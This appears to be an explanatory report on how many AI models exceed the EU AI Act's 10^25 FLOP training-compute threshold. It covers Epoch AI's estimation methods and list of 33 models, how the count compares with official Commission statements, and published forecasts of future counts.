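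The result also depends on how much generated text the company discarded. If it had generated 30 trillion tokens and kept the best 10 trillion, generating the text alone would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, putting the small model over the threshold. Epoch AI would be unlikely to notice, since companies rarely publish such figures. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for the possibility that reusing an existing model in this way reduces the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Multiplying the 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of the small model's own training by ten would also put it just over the threshold.

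In October 2026, the company does not yet have to meet the systemic-risk duties for any of the three releases. The base model was on the market before August 2025, so it has until 2027, and the reasoning version shares that deadline. The small model is below the threshold. In the last row of the table, the second company probably had to comply as soon as it released its version, while the company that did most of the training still had almost two years to comply.

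### Common errors

Counting by product name treats variants of the same model as separate models, as in the first row of the table. Recording the pre-training run behind each release and counting the runs avoids this. Another company's modification adds a model only if it passes the one-third test. If the provider has not said what a release is based on, the person counting has to guess, and should mark the entry as a guess.

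Unreleased models can be wrongly counted or wrongly left out. The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a rumour that a laboratory has trained a very large model does not add a covered model. But the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that an insurer developed only to decide claims from European customers could therefore count even if the insurer never offers it for sale. A large model that a company keeps in-house to train smaller ones for sale is harder to classify.

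If a company notifies the Commission about a model before release and then abandons it, the Commission will have received a notification but there will be no covered model. Orrick notes that the AI Office had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

The last common error is to treat a tracker's list as the list of models the law covers. A tracker may include a model that is not on the EU market or whose provider has rebutted the presumption. It may also omit covered models because nobody outside the company knows how much compute was used to train them. Epoch AI's data for 2023 includes 70 notable base models, of which only 44 have a known figure for training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which a list based on compute would not include.

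On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That number is close to Epoch AI's count of 33 but does not confirm it either, because the requests concerned training data summaries and copyright compliance, which all providers of general-purpose models must address, including providers of models far below 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office sent a separate set of requests about safety and security, but the Commission has not named the companies that received them.

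## Count the models above the threshold

Outsiders counting the models above 10^25 FLOP must rely on public information, and many companies publish too little to calculate a model's compute directly. Epoch AI searches for models that might be large enough, estimates the compute of each, and lists those whose estimate reaches the threshold. It rated its estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models on its mid-2025 list, so the total depends mostly on how it dealt with the other 24.

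### Where the candidates come from

Epoch AI started with companies known to have enough hardware for a very large training run. It reviewed every recent release from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, and looked more briefly at other developers in its database. It also went through the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

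That could still miss a strong model from a little-known company, so it also searched test results. The tests included MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models. A model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to be above the threshold: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models, it set a lower bar, using the scores of models known to be just below the threshold, such as Llama 3 70B.

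A low bar admits many models below the compute threshold, but this does little harm because each candidate still needs its own compute estimate. The search is more likely to miss models above the AI Act's threshold that perform badly or whose developers publish no scores.

In an earlier and broader search by the same organisation, *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) looked for models above 10^23 FLOP. They ran keyword searches in 15 languages and read the first 100 results for each. They found many large models they had not heard of on the Chinese search engine Baidu. They concluded that some models are impossible to find this way, because companies that sell security software or business services rarely disclose technical details, and a laboratory may keep a model secret. This is probably a smaller problem at 10^25 FLOP, since few companies can afford the chips,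 but nobody outside those companies can rule out undisclosed models at that scale.

### From a candidate to an estimate

When a developer reports a model's training compute, no estimate is needed. Inflection AI, for example, reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2.

The next best option, according to *Estimation*, a page of Epoch AI's database documentation, is to calculate compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. This is the 6 × P × D formula, multiplied by the number of passes if the developer goes through the same data more than once. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP for one pass and 6 × 10^24 for two. Most of the nine high-precision estimates come from this method, including those for Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

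Epoch AI likes the hardware method less because Epoch usually has to guess what share of the chips' peak speed the developer achieved. In large training runs, that share is typically 30% to 50%. If a run is estimated at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP assuming 30%, the estimate rises to 1.5 × 10^25 assuming 50%, so whether a model counts as above the threshold can depend on the guess. If the developer has not said which number format the chips used, the estimate can be off by another factor of four.

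The hardware method also works with second-hand information, but the errors are larger. For GPT-4, the training time and number of chips come from reporting outside OpenAI. Epoch AI lists the model's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and calls the estimate low-precision.

Epoch AI's main database uses different labels. "Confident" means that the true value should be within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90% confidence. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry, which taken literally would put its compute anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The labels on the list of 33 have no stated margins, and GPT-4 is "low-precision" there but "Speculative" in the database, so the two sets of labels may not match.

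Sometimes a model's training compute can be estimated only from what the training cost. The estimate for Mistral Large starts by dividing the known training cost by a cloud company's price for renting chips, which gives the chip-hours. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper end is nine times the lower, but the whole range is above the 10^25 threshold, so the estimate is precise enough for a count. Even a more precise estimate may not be enough if it is close to the threshold.

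Inflection-2.5 is on the list because of an assumption about its compute. Inflection AI said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. But the model outperforms Inflection-2 on a range of tests, so Epoch AI assumed it used at least as much compute as its predecessor and entered it at 1.0 × 10^25. This argument is weak because developers regularly get better results from the same compute or less.

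### Working backwards from test scores

Epoch AI estimates the compute of seven of the 33 models mainly from their test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that matches the model's score on each test with a published result, and takes the median of these values.

In its simplest form, such a curve is

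s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (log10 C − m)))

where s is the share of correct answers, C is the training compute, m sets the compute at which a model gets half the answers right, and k sets how steep the curve is. Solving for compute gives

log10 C = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

Suppose m is 24.5 and k is 2 for some test. A score of 80% then corresponds to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 90% to 4.0 × 10^25 and 95% to 9.4 × 10^25. Going from 90% to 95% multiplies the estimate by almost as much as going from 80% to 90%, so a test on which every strong model scores above 90% is of little use for estimating compute.

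Training efficiency is a more serious problem, because the curve gives the compute that the reference models needed for a given score, and a developer with better methods needs less. To limit the error, Epoch AI used only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, because Google released that model later than the others and the estimate would probably have been too high.

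Epoch AI then tested the method on models whose compute it already knew. It removed one model from the data, fitted the curves to the rest, estimated the missing model's compute and compared the result with the true figure. It also repeated the test with the whole Llama 3 family removed at once.

| Removed from the data | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
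| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest model | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle model | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

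The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For a count, errors near the threshold matter more than the average error. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama 3 model above 10^25 FLOP, when both were slightly below it. If Alibaba had not disclosed the compute of Qwen-2.5 72B, the model might well be on the list. The method never put a model from above the threshold below it, but the test included only one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, which used nearly four times the threshold.

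The estimates for seven models depend mainly on this method: Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6 × 10^25 FLOP each), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2 × 10^25), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GLM-4-Plus (3.6 × 10^25 each), GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25) and GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25). If every estimate were 2.2 times too high, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would drop below the threshold and GPT-4 Turbo would be right on it. If every estimate were five times too high, only GPT-4.5 would remain above it.

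It is unlikely that all seven are wrong in the same direction by that much. If the errors in the table are typical, and equally likely to be too high or too low, about six of the seven models should really be above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimates instead tend to be too high, as five of the seven in the table were, the figure is five or six. This calculation is based on only seven tests and leaves out other evidence, such as a statement that Claude 3 Opus took a similar amount of compute to GPT-4. But it suggests that the method has added one or two models too many, not five.

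These estimates should not be used as evidence on whether compute predicts capability. Epoch AI excludes them from such analyses because it derived the compute from test scores. If the list were used to compare the test scores of models above and below 10^25 FLOP, any gap would partly reflect how the compute was estimated.

### Models without a figure

Eight models are on the list without a compute estimate. Three of them, OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are reasoning models, which do extra computation while they answer, so their scores do not depend on training compute in the same way. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek was the only developer of such models to have shared detailed information about its training. Epoch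 AI included the three because they probably build on models at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and because OpenAI and Google have the hardware to train models above the threshold.

This may conflict with its rule of counting one model per large training run. If o1 was developed from GPT-4o itself, the two should be a single entry. The same applies to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro if they share a base with another model on the list. Only the companies know which of these models share a base, and the total would fall by up to three if they do.

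GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro are on the list because of their performance and their developers' resources. The remaining three, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video. Video models have no standard tests, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Viewers preferred Sora and Veo 2 to Movie Gen, and both developers have ample hardware, so Epoch AI concluded that these models had probably taken more compute. It classed Kling and Seedance, two other strong video models, as uncertain. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models above the threshold.

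### The 33 models

The table sorts the mid-2025 list by developer and by the label that Epoch AI gave each estimate.

| Developer | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Sora |
| Google | – | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2, Veo 3 |
| Anthropic | – | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
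| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth | – | – |
| xAI | Grok-2, Grok-3 | – | – |
| Mistral AI | – | Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2 | – |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | Inflection-2.5 | – |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 (0116) | GLM-4-Plus | – |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | – | – |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | – | – |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | – | – |
| Aramco | – | Aramco Metabrain AI | – |
| Total | 9 | 14 | 10 |

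OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models, but none of the 19 is in the high-precision column. Counting only that column would give nine models and leave out GPT-4, the one model that the Commission named without qualification in 2023. The nine are mostly models whose developers disclosed the most, so they are a poor guide to how many models are above the threshold.

Even some of the nine are uncertain. Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth at the time, so the figure for that model was preliminary. Inflection-2 is at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Act requires more than 10^25, so whether it counts depends on how Inflection AI rounded the number. The Commission would accept an error of 30% in companies' own estimates, and an error that large could put Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10^25) and GLM-4 (1.2 × 10^25) below the threshold.

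Epoch AI also identified 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. For some, the estimated range includes 10^25 FLOP. For others, Epoch AI had too little information to make an estimate but suspected a large training run because of the model's ranking and the developer's resources.

| What the count includes | Number of models |
|---|---|
| High-precision estimates only | 9 |
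| High-precision and low-precision estimates | 23 |
| The whole list | 33 |
| The whole list and the 22 uncertain models | 55 |

Neither the lowest total, nine, nor the highest, 55, is likely. The total would be nine only if every model with a weaker estimate, including all of OpenAI's, were below the threshold. For it to be 55, Epoch AI would have to be wrong about all 22 models that it thinks are below. Errors in the two groups also partly cancel out. If each of the 22 had a one-in-five chance of being above the threshold, four or five of them would be, which would offset a similar number of models wrongly included in the 33.

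A reasonable middle estimate is that 33 of the models Epoch AI could find are above the threshold, though the true number may well differ by several in either direction. The total is safer to quote than the status of any one model, such as GPT-4 Turbo or Mistral Large. Only the provider's own calculation can establish whether a model near the threshold is above it.

### Counts from 2024 and 2025

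The published counts rose quickly over a single year.

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | One officially reported, at least three estimated, perhaps a handful more | Heim and Koessler |
| April 2025 | About 30 | Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| June 2025 | Over 30 | Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* |
| Mid-2025 | 33, and 22 more not ruled out | Epoch AI |

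All four counts draw on the same organisation's data, so their agreement in 2025 does not independently confirm them. The increase since July 2024 is also smaller than it looks. Heim and Koessler considered only models available in the EU, and named Inflection-2 as the reported model and Gemini Ultra, GPT-4 and Inflection-2.5 as examples of estimated ones. By the end of June 2024, at least eight other models on the later list were already public: GPT-4 Turbo, GLM-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, Nemotron-4 340B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With hindsight, the figure for that summer should have been at least twelve, though some of these models may not have been available in the EU.

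Many of these models were missing from earlier counts because researchers left out models whose compute was unknown. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues excluded Claude 3 and Sora from their main dataset because nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knew how much compute they had used, and listed such models in a separate table. The 2025 list includes Claude 3 Opus, with compute estimated from test scores, and Sora, with no estimate. Part of the rise from a few models to 33 therefore reflects researchers' greater willingness to estimate compute. Sorting the latest list by release date measures real growth better than comparing totals published in different years.

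Epoch AI wrote that developers announced roughly two models above the threshold per month during 2024. About 18 of the 33 models on the list were announced that year, or about 1.5 per month. Rounding may explain the difference, but two per month would be 24 models over the year, a third more than the list contains for 2024.

Counts are also least complete for recent months. Epoch AI aims to add major models to its database within two weeks of release and adds others during periodic reviews. Kumar and Manning found that entries can appear months after a model's release, and that the database's focus on notable models makes counts too low. The second problem gets worse the longer a threshold stays fixed. Every model trained with 10^25 FLOP attracted attention when that was the largest scale anyone had reached, but one trained now may get little press coverage and few citations. Epoch AI expects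 its projections to fall short of the full number for this reason.

### Getting a newer count

Epoch AI's list page still showed the mid-2025 table in autumn 2026, and the table is clearly out of date. It omits xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI gives as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or around 50 times the EU threshold. The count of 33 models is not current, because the list ends before August 2025, when the obligations began to apply.

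Epoch AI's main database is more current and has over 3,600 models of all sizes, but its page does not give a total for those above 10^25 FLOP. Readers have to download the file and filter it to get one, and the choice of filter can change the count by a third. For example, the mid-2025 table has 33 entries, but only 25 include a compute figure, so filtering on the compute column drops o1, o3, GPT-4.1, Sora and four others. A filter for values strictly greater than 10^25 also removes the two Inflection models, which leaves 23. The interactive charts also omit models without a compute estimate.

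A 19 March 2026 copy of the files on DataHub, a site that hosts public datasets, has two columns that avoid part of this problem. One marks models that Epoch AI estimates were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the other marks models that may have been. They correspond roughly to the 33 and the 22. Both columns are in the file of frontier models, so the count should start there. The column for the base model then helps to find entries that come from the same training run.

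In September 2025, Epoch AI defined a "frontier" model as one of the ten largest by training compute at the time of its release. It later narrowed this to the five largest. Filtering on the frontier label will miss some of the models a regulator has to deal with, because a model can be well above 10^25 FLOP and still not qualify. And because the definition changed, filtering files from different years will give different results for the same period.

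DataHub gives about 21,600 rows for the file of all models, roughly six times the number of models in the database. This is probably because long notes in the file contain line breaks, which a simple line count treats as new entries. A program that parses the file correctly avoids this error. Anyone who publishes a count of models above the threshold should state the date of the file, the column used and how the count treats models without a compute figure. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a change from 33 comes from new models or a new filter.

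## Explain the gap between expectation and count

Counting companies instead of models removes most of the gap between "a handful" and 33. The models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list come from 12 developers, four of which may never have offered a listed model in the EU. Much of the remaining gap arose because the threshold stayed fixed while the largest training runs grew far beyond it and other companies began training models above it too.

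The main cause of the gap differs between official statements. In December 2023 the European Commission named two models, which is the same unit as the count of 33, so growth in the number of models explains nearly all of the difference. In November 2024 it wrote of "a handful of companies", so that gap comes mainly from comparing companies with models.

### Companies and models

The table groups the list by developer. The last column gives the compute estimate for each developer's largest model that has one, as a multiple of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

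| Developer | Models | Largest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | 5 | 15 (Claude Opus 4) |
| xAI | 2 | 46 (Grok-3) |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 (Llama 4 Behemoth) |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | 3.6 (GLM-4-Plus) |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 2.1 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 1.0 (both models) |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 (Doubao-pro) |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 (Nemotron-4 340B) |
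| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 (Pangu Ultra) |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 (Aramco Metabrain AI) |
| Total | 33 | |

The Commission never said how many companies it meant by "a handful". If it meant five, the gap was 28 before the grouping (33 minus five) and is seven after it (12 minus five), so the change of unit removes three quarters of the gap. The effect looks smaller in ratios, since 33 is 6.6 times five and 12 is still 2.4 times five.

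OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI alone account for 23 of the 33 models. The other seven companies have ten between them.

### Models the Act may not reach

Six of the 33 models may not belong in a comparison with an EU statement, because they may not have been available in the EU. Meta had not released Llama 4 Behemoth. The other five are Aramco Metabrain AI, built by the Saudi oil company, and four Chinese models: Doubao-pro, GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus and Pangu Ultra. Their developers mainly served customers in their own countries, and Epoch AI's list does not record where each model was available.

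These five are not clearly excluded. A Chinese developer that sold online access to a single German firm, for example, might have placed its model on the EU market even if it never advertised there.

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning were unsure whether video generators would count as general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines normally include them, so Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 stay in the count.

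Without the six, there are 27 models from eight companies, only three companies more than five. Meta remains because of Llama 3.1 405B, while Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI drop out.

How much each step seems to explain depends on which is applied first. Grouping first removes 21 from the total, and the legal conditions then remove four. If the legal conditions come first, they remove six and grouping removes 19. Either order leaves eight, so precise percentages for each cause would mean little.

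### The count at the time of each statement

A fair test compares what an official expected with the models that existed when the official spoke. The table sorts the models by the date their developers announced them. It relies on hindsight, because Epoch AI identified many of the models, or estimated their compute, only later.

| Date | Models | Companies | Models without the six | Companies without the six |
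|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023: the Commission names two models | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 13 March 2024: the European Parliament adopts the Act | 11 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| 20 November 2024: the Commission writes of a handful of companies | 20 | 11 | 16 | 8 |
| Mid-2025: Epoch AI's list | 33 | 12 | 27 | 8 |

The four models of December 2023 are GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Kumar and Manning also count four for that year. For the end of 2024, they cite 24 models from an earlier version of Epoch AI's data. The later list has 22 announced by then. Small differences like this are normal because Epoch AI revises its estimates.

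Between November 2024 and mid-2025 the list gained 13 models but only one company, Huawei. Without the six doubtful models, the number of companies did not change. The difference between the November 2024 statement and the mid-2025 list is therefore mostly due to new models from companies that already had one above the threshold.

The list is also a running total, which never falls when a developer replaces a model. By mid-2025, developers had newer versions of 14 of the 33:

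- OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and o1
- Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Veo 2
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- Grok-2, Mistral Large, Inflection-2 and GLM-4

Excluding Behemoth, which had not been released, leaves 18 current models. Deciding which models are current involves some judgement. GPT-4o, for example, counts because it was still the default model in ChatGPT, although OpenAI had released newer ones.

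However, developers often keep replaced models available to business customers, who may have built products on them, and nobody can recall a model such as Llama 3.1 405B that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI's list has no withdrawal dates, so any count of the models still available is a rough estimate. Four of the 14 had probably been withdrawn: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Mistral Large and Inflection-2. About 28 of the 33 models would then still have been available somewhere, so withdrawals explain little of the gap.

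Replacement matters more, because the European Commission linked systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time" in its questions and answers. It said that this group might change as the technology advanced and as society adapted to more capable models. On that description, GPT-4 could one day leave the group, even though it will always be on a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

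### Growth against a fixed threshold

GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 times as much compute as the threshold. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was at five times the threshold that December and Grok-3 at 46 times in February 2025. From GPT-4 to Grok-3, the largest known training run grew by a factor of 22 in 23 months. As an annual rate, that is

(46 ÷ 2.1)^(12/23) ≈ 5.0

or slightly above the four to five times a year that Kumar and Manning give for the past decade.

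Grok-3's estimate is far above the others, though. The next largest on the list is 15 times the threshold, for Claude Opus 4, and that figure is speculative. The median of the 25 models with an estimate is 2.5 times the threshold. New flagships also don't always need more compute than their predecessors. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that Epoch AI found GPT-5 took less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. It also reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. A model at 46 times the threshold can therefore be much closer in capability to one at five times than their difference in compute would lead one to expect.

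Even so, the threshold now mostly covers models trained with far less compute than the largest. In December 2023, all four models above it had used at least a fifth as much compute as the largest. By mid-2025, 19 of the 25 models with a compute estimate had used less than a tenth as much as Grok-3.

Rising budgets explain most of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that hardware spending for the largest training run has grown about threefold a year, while the compute used has grown 4.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.5 comes from chips that do more work per dollar and from longer training runs.

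Companies with smaller budgets cross the threshold later. Suppose a follower always trains with a fixed fraction of the leader's compute, and both grow 4.6-fold a year. If the leader has r times as much compute as the follower, the follower's delay in years is

t = ln r ÷ ln 4.6

A company with a tenth of the leader's compute crosses the threshold about 18 months after the leader, and one with a hundredth crosses it after three years. Some companies followed much sooner. Zhipu AI announced GLM-4, at 1.2 times the threshold, in January 2024, and Mistral AI released Mistral Large, at 1.1 times, in February, both within a year of GPT-4.

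Better chips also make a fixed compute threshold easier to reach. Leaked data analysed by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and cited by Transformer, suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same period would have taken about 12,000 A100s. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that the newer H100 is about three times as powerful as the A100. About 4,000 H100s would therefore be enough. Many more companies can buy or rent 4,000 chips than 12,000, and the cost of crossing the threshold is no longer unusual for a leading developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was 3.6 times the threshold.

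The number of models above a threshold depends on total training compute as well as on how much the leading developer uses. Kumar and Manning estimate that the notable models of 2023 took 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total, of which Gemini 1.0 Ultra accounted for more than a third. That total would have been enough for 13 models trained at exactly the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It had been growing 6.3-fold a year since 2017, and even a threefold rise in 2024 would have been enough for 40 models.

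Better training methods lower the number of models over the threshold, because they let developers build strong models with less compute. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 attracted worldwide attention in early 2025, but neither is on the list of 33. Without such improvements, more companies would probably have had to cross the threshold to compete.

### Were the officials wrong?

The Commission's December 2023 statement was accurate, or very nearly so, when it was made. It left out GPT-4 Turbo and Inflection-2. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-4 Turbo came from a new pre-training run, so it may be a version of GPT-4. Inflection-2's reported compute equals the threshold but does not exceed it. A strict count could therefore give the same two models the Commission named.

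The Commission's estimate of "a handful of companies" was a little low in November 2024, when eight companies had models above the threshold that were probably or certainly available in the EU. The Commission was describing companies that "currently" developed such models, so the count drops to seven without Inflection AI, most of whose staff had moved to Microsoft that spring. The Commission's wording was reasonable for the time, since outsiders had not yet estimated the compute of several of these companies' models.

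The assumption behind the code of practice holds up less well. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) assumes that there will be only a small number of models with systemic risk and of providers. The chairs wanted the code to suit models released in 2025 and later, so this assumption had to last. With hindsight, 16 to 20 models were above the threshold on the day they published it. Eight providers might still be a small number, but they had at least 16 models between them, which is hardly a small number, and more were coming every month.

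The chairs could reply that they meant the most capable models, regardless of compute. Their July 2025 statement, on the Future of Life Institute's page, named o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. The eight companies also fall within the chairs' range of 5 to 15 providers. The chairs' remark that the threshold covered a handful of models "when the Act passed" was true at the time of the political deal in December 2023, but developers had announced 11 such models by the Parliament's vote three months later.

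Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, called the assumption a bad one when it reappeared in the third draft of the code. She expected AI to become decentralised and use little energy, and thought the dominance of a few companies might rest on a bubble. She was right about the number of models, but her reasons don't explain it. Three companies account for 19 of the 33 models, and the count rose because developers used more computation. If AI does develop as she expected, the 10^25 FLOP threshold could miss many capable models.

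A more serious objection to the official statements is that anyone could have seen the growth coming. Researchers had measured the rise in training compute well before December 2023, and lower thresholds had already filled up. Kumar and Manning give these totals for notable models at the end of each year:

| Threshold | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2 | 9 | 29 | 54 |
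| 10^24 FLOP | 0 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists 127 models known to be above 10^23 FLOP by October 2024, and 94 more that probably were. Epoch AI attributed these numbers to rising investment and cheaper hardware, the same two reasons that apply at 10^25 FLOP.

An official could have made a rough forecast from these figures. At four to five times a year, compute grows tenfold in about 18 months, so the official could have taken the 19 models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2023 and expected about 19 above 10^25 by the middle of 2025. The real figure was 33, so the forecast would have been too low, but it would have given the Commission reason to expect far more than two. Epoch AI added some of these models later, so an official in 2023 would have had somewhat less data but could still have seen the pattern.

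In its defence, the Commission did say that the number of companies "may change in the future". This caveat was true but weak, because the Commission didn't say whether the number would rise or fall, even though the total number of models above a fixed threshold could only rise. The number of companies could fall if some stopped developing large models, as Inflection AI nearly did, but in 2024 it was rising quickly.

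The Commission's better defence is that it intended to keep the threshold near the frontier. According to its *General FAQ*, it "must adjust this threshold when necessary to account for technological developments", but it has not yet done so. The officials were largely right about the market they described. Their mistake was to publish no estimate of how quickly that description would go out of date, although their approach depended on updating the threshold in time.

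The official language has the same ambiguity. In September 2026, the European Commission's page on the code still described the safety chapter as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". It treated these as the same providers that have duties under Article 55, although a company can now cross the threshold for those duties with a model far less advanced than the leading ones.

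## Forecast how many models will cross

The Commission never estimated how quickly the number of models above its threshold would grow, but two groups of researchers did in spring 2025. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so a gap in it affects both.

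### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning begin with all the compute that will be available for AI and work out how many models it is enough for.

They had two estimates of how fast this compute grows. The total that went into training notable models rose 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. A forecast by Romeo Dean, written for the scenario *AI 2027*, has the compute for all AI work growing only 3.4-fold a year, because the capacity of the world's AI chips grows 2.25-fold and the share of it in use grows 1.5-fold. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the other:

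0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 ≈ 4.1

The forecasters admit that their weights are subjective, but equal weights raise the median forecast for 2028 only from 165 to 195 models.

Next, they assume that 40% of the compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Developers use the rest to run models for customers and do experiments.

The training compute then has to be divided among models of different sizes. For this Kumar and Manning use a pattern that held in every year from 2017 to 2023:

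A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's compute as a fraction of the year's largest training run, and A(m) is the share of the year's training compute that goes to models of that size or smaller. The exponent k was always close to 1, so the forecast varies it between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models up to a tenth the size of the largest get a tenth of the compute, and larger models get the other 90%.

They also need the size of the largest run, which they set at between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. They made low percentages more likely than in the past because they expected more companies to train at the largest scale. A computer program then draws models at random from each size range until it has used up the compute for that range. It repeats the whole forecast 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which produces these medians and 90% ranges:

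| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

These are running totals, so the medians for 10^25 FLOP imply 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

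### A version to work by hand

A few lines of arithmetic come close to these results and show why the yearly number keeps rising. Suppose k is 1 and the largest run always takes 20% of the year's training compute. The total is then five times the largest run, and the 90% that goes to models within a factor of ten of it is 4.5 times the largest run. A typical model in that range, taking the geometric mean, has 1/√10 or about 0.32 of the largest run's compute. The number of models is therefore

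4.5 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 14

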